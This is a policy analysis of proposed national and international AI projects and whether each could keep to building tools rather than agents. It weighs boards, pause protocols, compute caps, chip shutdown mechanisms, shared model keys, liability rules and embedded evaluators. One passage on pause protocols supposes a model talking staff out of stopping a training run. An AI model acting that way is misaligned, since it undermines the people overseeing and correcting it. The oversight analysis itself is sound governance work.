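Most published plans for a national AI project would build agents, and the best-known ones would build them as fast as possible. Whether a plan could support a tool-only policy depends partly on what it would build, who could lift its limits, and what its managers would do if a rival caught up. A few plans have strong limits, but these mostly restrict dangerous or very powerful AI, so a project could obey them all and still run agents.

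### Projects founded to win a race

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a program like the Manhattan Project aimed at "racing to and acquiring an Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) capability" (quoted in Hastings-Woodhouse). Since AGI would work without supervision, the commission was in effect asking for agents.

In "The Project", a 2024 essay from *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicts that some form of government AGI project will exist by 2027 or 2028. The leading companies would merge into it more or less voluntarily, Congress would spend trillions of dollars on chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. Aschenbrenner doesn't think the state has to own the companies, which could work for the Defense Department as Boeing and Lockheed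 Martin do.

Agents are central to this plan. Perhaps a hundred million AI systems would automate AI research, making ten years of progress in one year. The project would use the results to rebuild the armed forces. Ordinary commercial uses would come later, once the world was stable. The project might therefore keep its best agents from the public for some years while using them in its laboratory and in the armed forces.

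Aschenbrenner proposes few limits. He wants Congress involved as a check and suggests that the Senate confirm key officials. He mostly trusts the courts, laws and military traditions that already restrain the government, along with a single chain of command, which in the United States has the president at the top.

A project founded to win a race starts with a mandate that works against holding back agents, and most of its staff would have joined to win. Congress would expect its director to deliver a lead over China, and legislators who had voted trillions of dollars for it would want to know why finished agents were sitting unused.

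Putting civilians in charge wouldn't change this much. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, argue for an open, civilian program like Apollo because they expect a secret military one to frighten the public and provoke China. Their program would still build AGI, and it would spread AI through the economy, with local offices to help small businesses adopt it. A project that measured its success by how many businesses used its AI would have trouble withholding the version those businesses most wanted. If the program took the same share of national income as Apollo, it would cost about $100 billion a year, close to what Anthropic has committed to spend on computing.

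### Whether a racing project could stop

Aschenbrenner replies that a project with a clear lead could use some of it for safety. He imagines officials wondering whether to delay the next training run by three months because of ambiguous test results, just as they receive intelligence reports that China has stolen the current model and is racing ahead. The delay would use up a quarter of a one-year lead, but all of the three-month lead that Raschka calculated over the best Chinese open-weight model, although American companies also have stronger models they haven't released.

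Merging the Western projects might lengthen their lead over China. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, points out that a merged project could pool its computing power, which would let it go slowly later. But it might also be more bureaucratic and try fewer ideas, and China might respond by merging its own projects or working harder to steal the American project's models. Hadshar and Davidson can't tell whether a merger would lengthen or shorten the lead overall.

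They also think a merged project might be less likely to pause at the crucial time, even with a longer lead. If its founders had presented it to the public as a way to beat China, slowing down would be politically harder. The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy supports this view, since it said the United States already led in military AI but still told officials to hurry.

Another reply is that the project could change its purpose. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, think a race to very powerful AI is far too dangerous and would prefer a worldwide halt. But they note that a national project could turn into one that enforces a halt, since it would already have the necessary export controls and security, and there would be fewer domestic developers to stop. The closest a racing project comes to choosing tools is their suggestion that it could aim at one specific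 strategic capability instead of AI that is better than people at everything, which might let it keep its AI less intelligent.

Getting the people in charge to make the switch would be difficult. Barnett and Scher acknowledge that these people might have to give up power. They would also need to notice the danger in time, but a rushed project will mostly find and solve the easy problems.

Hadshar and Davidson also argue that a single project would face weaker checks. A company with competitors has to sell good AI widely, or its customers will leave. A monopoly would do so only if a rule required it, and they write that such rules would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival", and therefore easier to abandon. Their worry was that a small group could gain too much power. Competition helps prevent that, but it doesn't help a tool-only policy, because it pushes companies to sell agents.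 A state monopoly wouldn't face that pressure, but its restraint would last only as long as somebody in power wanted it.

### Aguirre's caps and liability

Aguirre also names his project after Apollo, but its goal is to make AI controllable. The government would pay for security features on chips, mathematical proofs that an AI system has properties such as a working off switch, secure versions of existing software, and scientific research with AI tools. He would rather have the state control computing power than own the most powerful AI. He argues that an American Manhattan Project would hardly speed up AI, since companies already spend as much as they can, but would prompt China to start its own.

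The limits in his program would apply to everyone. Developers would report large uses of computing power. Governments would cap the computation that goes into any model, initially at 10<sup>27</sup> operations, and the speed at which it runs, initially at 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second. The most capable systems would need a license. Chips could enforce some of these rules by shutting down unless an authority kept renewing their permission to run, and each renewal could require several authorities to agree.

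The caps don't separate tools from agents, because a model below the cap becomes an agent once somebody adds a wrapper. Aguirre's liability rule does more to distinguish them. Under that rule, a developer whose AI was highly capable, general and autonomous would pay for any harm it did, even if the developer had been careful. If the AI was passive, meaning it could do little by itself, the developer would normally pay only when at fault.

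Aguirre's liability rule is probably the best measure in any of these plans against market pressure, because it could make a tool more profitable than an agent. A company can still lose no more than it owns, so Aguirre would also make executives personally liable, in some cases criminally, and let judges order a company to stop. The rule would do little about military demand, because people can sue the American government only where it has agreed to let them, and generals would not pay the damages themselves.

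Keeping the caps effective would take repeated political effort. Aguirre cites a study that found the computation needed to reach a given performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If that held for the most capable AI, a cap would have to fall to about a sixteenth of its original level within three years to hold ability steady. A government that disliked the cap could make it ineffective without repealing it, by leaving it unchanged.

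Aguirre wants the United States and China each to decide against building AI far smarter than people, and then to sign an agreement that they can verify through the few companies that make advanced chips. He argues that such AI would take power from whoever built it, so a country would gain nothing by building it first. If he is right, a country has no reason to copy a rival that succeeds. But the argument doesn't cover ordinary agents that people can control. A rival that used those to run supply lines or plan air raids might gain a real advantage, and its neighbors would want the same.

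### A board that can refuse

Hastings-Woodhouse asks how to make a US national AI project safer, without taking a position on whether there should be one. She proposes seven features: reporting rules, pause protocols, a board, auditors and risk monitors, a unit for intelligence and crisis planning, research on verifying treaties, and a plan for automated research. The project would still aim to build AGI, but it should be willing to abandon the goal of building it quickly.

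Under the pause protocols, any member of the technical staff who saw an imminent danger could stop a training run. One designated colleague would carry out the request and have no contact with the model, in case it could talk them out of it. Within about an hour, the staff would send a written justification to the compliance and risk teams. If those teams found the threat credible, the matter would go to the board and a senior official a few hours later. Only the board could decide on a long pause, though the president could also order a halt. Hastings-Woodhouse compares this to Toyota's factories, where any worker can pull a cord to stop the production line. A saboteur could also misuse the power to pause, which is one reason longer pauses need approval from more senior people.

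The board would consist of civilian technical experts, and an act of Congress would make its decisions binding. Developers would have to give the board a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe for a particular use. They would need one before and after the main training run, before using the model inside the project, and before giving it access to more systems, data or computing power. The board would have to approve each step by more than a simple majority.

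The rule on access matters most for a tool-only policy, because it covers the step that turns a tool into an agent. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests one possible template, the board that oversees safety at American nuclear weapons plants, which has up to five members, no more than three of them from one party. If a five-member AI board copied this limit and required a two-thirds vote, four members would have to agree to connect a model. Any two could block the connection, and the president's party would need at least one vote from outside the party to approve it.

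If the board deadlocked, the model would stay switched off, but Aguirre's caps would gradually weaken if the legislature deadlocked. Hastings-Woodhouse also concedes that nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than today's, so a project that followed her rules would probably have to pause, perhaps for a long time.

However, the board would judge whether a system was technically safe and leave strategy to others as far as possible, so it would have little reason to refuse a reliable agent. Like the Atomic Energy Commission, it would also depend on presidents, who appoint its members and may try to remove them. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, one of the five members of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Hastings-Woodhouse calls perhaps the closest analogy for her board's powers. Hanson said Trump had given no cause.

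Two of the other features address pressures that have ended earlier restraints. The intelligence unit would be separate from the people building AI, so that the developers couldn't exaggerate a rival's progress to justify going faster. The project would also put a hard limit on how much its own AI could speed up research. If AI made research thirty times faster, people might have to do at least thirty times as much checking to keep up.

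If the project paused, the intelligence unit would have a plan ready for telling China about the pause, showing it evidence of the danger and proposing a treaty. Hastings-Woodhouse also wants a plan for the case in which China is about to reach AGI first, but doesn't say what should be in it. A tool-only policy would be hardest to keep in that case.

### An international project with shared keys

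Foreign governments could hold a veto that a president can't remove. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) models the project on Intelsat, the consortium of governments that built a worldwide satellite network. The project's nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more companies to build AGI and eventually AI far beyond it, so this project wouldn't be limited to tools either.

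Member countries would need the project's permission to train any model with more than 10<sup>27</sup> operations, the same limit as Aguirre's cap, but the project itself could exceed it. Its training runs might be three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise have attempted, to give it a long enough lead to slow down at dangerous moments. According to the note, even a few months' pause would be very valuable.

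The United States would hold 52 percent of the shares and could settle ordinary questions alone. Major decisions, including when to deploy a model, would need the support of two-thirds of the votes and two-thirds of the founders. A president who wanted to release an agent would therefore have to persuade five other founders. All the founders could switch off the data centers, half of which would be outside the United States. If the technology allowed, each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model, and nobody could use it unless six of them agreed.

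These are the strongest protections in any of the plans against one country's generals or a newly elected president. But the draft treaty at the end of the note is weaker than the proposal it is supposed to carry out. It requires two-thirds of the votes for major decisions but not the founders' separate agreement. Companies could buy non-voting shares, up to 23 percent of the total. If they bought the full 23 percent and only voting shares counted, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5 percent, enough to make every major decision alone.

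The project would also bring back some market pressure, since its nine member governments would receive profits in proportion to what they invested and would expect a return. Countries that refused to stop training their own advanced models would lose all trade in AI. That might make small rivals comply, but it would matter less to a country that could build its own chips. China could join, though not as a founder.

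*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a similar partnership of the United States, its allies and private companies. Countries could import the most advanced chips only if an international agency had certified their rules on AI. This requirement would give a government a reason to keep its restrictions after an election. Belfield expects the institutions to take years or decades to build, but companies already sell agents.

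### Between the state and the company

Officials could use their powers under soft nationalization to demand AI agents just as effectively as to forbid them. In its dispute with Anthropic, the government used its influence to ask for fewer limits.

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) proposes leaving the development of AGI to one or more companies whose shares people all over the world could buy. Foreign governments could buy shares too, perhaps up to 20 percent each. The American government could still ban a product or stop development, but it would promise not to nationalize the companies or impose punitive taxes on them.

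Bostrom wants the company to be widely owned, partly so that rich and powerful shareholders will defend it against confiscation. They would presumably also defend it against a ban on its most profitable product. He expects profit to strongly influence what the company sells, but thinks AGI could affect shareholders' lives so much that they would care about other things too. If a company chose not to sell something harmful, a competitor might sell it instead, which Bostrom sees as a reason to have one AGI company, or very few.

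The plan offers less protection against the military. Bostrom compares AGI companies to defense contractors, which the government doesn't own but controls closely because it is their main customer and inspects their work. He thinks the government would plausibly want full access to the most capable AI. Even a company with shareholders in forty countries would find it hard to refuse that access.

### What public shareholders would want

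Senator Bernie Sanders's bill of June 2026 would create a public fund to hold half the stock of large AI companies. Aguirre suggests a milder version, in which governments use part of the taxes they collect from AI companies to buy shares in them and pay citizens a dividend. Owning half the stock wouldn't necessarily give the fund control. At Anthropic, for example, the founders could still use their special share to outvote it on most matters.

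If the fund had control, it isn't obvious whether its owners would want fewer agents or more revenue. Suppose the companies earn $100 billion a year from tools and would earn $1 trillion from agents. The fund's half, divided among 340 million Americans, would be about $150 each a year from tools or $1,500 from agents. Someone with a $60,000 job would gain about $1,300 a year from agents, but would be worse off on average if agents raised the yearly chance of losing that job by more than about 2 percentage points. This ignores cheaper goods and the chance of finding other work, but many workers could sensibly vote for tools.

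Ordinary shareholders would vote differently, because wealthier people hold more of the votes. By Bostrom's figures, the richest 1 percent of Americans own 54 percent of the country's publicly traded shares, and most of them have little to fear from losing a salary. Equal public ownership would give people who live on their wages a larger share of the vote, and many of them are already uneasy about AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, an AP-NORC poll from October 2026, found that 64 percent of American adults held that view.

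Managers or politicians would cast the fund's votes on citizens' behalf, and they would see the revenue every year. The American government has already relaxed a security restriction for a share of the proceeds. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay it 15 percent of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for export licenses. That November, Norway's parliament suspended its oil fund's ethical rules for a review, after the government warned that the rules might force the fund to sell its shares in the largest American technology companies. A public fund could support a tool-only policy if the law told it to put safety before returns, but the temptation to change that law would grow as profits rose.

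### What binds the companies

Bostrom notes that directors of ordinary American companies already have considerable freedom to look beyond immediate profit, so public benefit status adds less than it might seem to. In Delaware, where most large American companies register, only shareholders with a sizable stake can sue a public benefit corporation for neglecting its purpose, so members of the public who feared its AI agents could not bring such a suit.

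The trust that chooses most of Anthropic's directors goes further, because its members have no financial stake in the company. They could appoint a board that favored tools. But when Anthropic described the trust in 2023, it said a large enough majority of shareholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. The trustees also can't pay for the data centers. Aschenbrenner rejects such structures altogether because, he says, they collapsed the first time anybody tested them. He presumably means the OpenAI board's attempt to fire Sam Altman in 2023.

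Outside assessors can find out what a laboratory runs on its own machines, which neither device can do. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six people from the nonprofit METR would have access much like employees'. Anthropic can remove narrow pieces of information from their reports but can't veto the reports. OpenAI reached agreements with METR and three other groups, according to *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), though it can ask them to delay publication.

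The first results came in November, when METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers go faster. Assessors like METR could tell the public if a leader that sold only tools was using agents for its own research, but they couldn't make it stop. A company under pressure could also end the arrangement.

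On November 30, 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. If the main companies kept to the agreement, it would ease the market pressure on all of them. But it wouldn't restrain a company that didn't sign, and the limits are supposed to rise over time.

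Perplexity, the proposed measure, is also poorly suited to agents. It measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that gives every correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. But developers make good agents largely by training them through trial and error on long tasks, which needn't improve their prediction of text, so a company could stop at the agreed perplexity and keep improving its agents. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic raised a similar objection in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), warning that the measure would push companies toward more of that training and would be easy to game.

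### The bills before Congress

A statute could bind all American companies and would be harder for a president to undo. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes three proposals, none of which has passed. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate advanced models and block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, so states could keep theirs if the federal government lost interest.

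Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. That would help a cautious company, because its domestic competitors would face the same wait, but the regulator could approve agents as easily as tools. A regulator in the Commerce Department would also answer to the same president as the Pentagon, and might find it hard to refuse a model the armed forces wanted.

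The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican supporter, comes closest to addressing the pressures on a leader that builds only tools. It would make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties, which would cost sellers of agents more than sellers of advice. It would also place government evaluators inside the companies and let officials limit how fast AI abilities grow. Most of its measures would start 18 months after passage, so if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would start in July 2028, six months before the next presidential inauguration.
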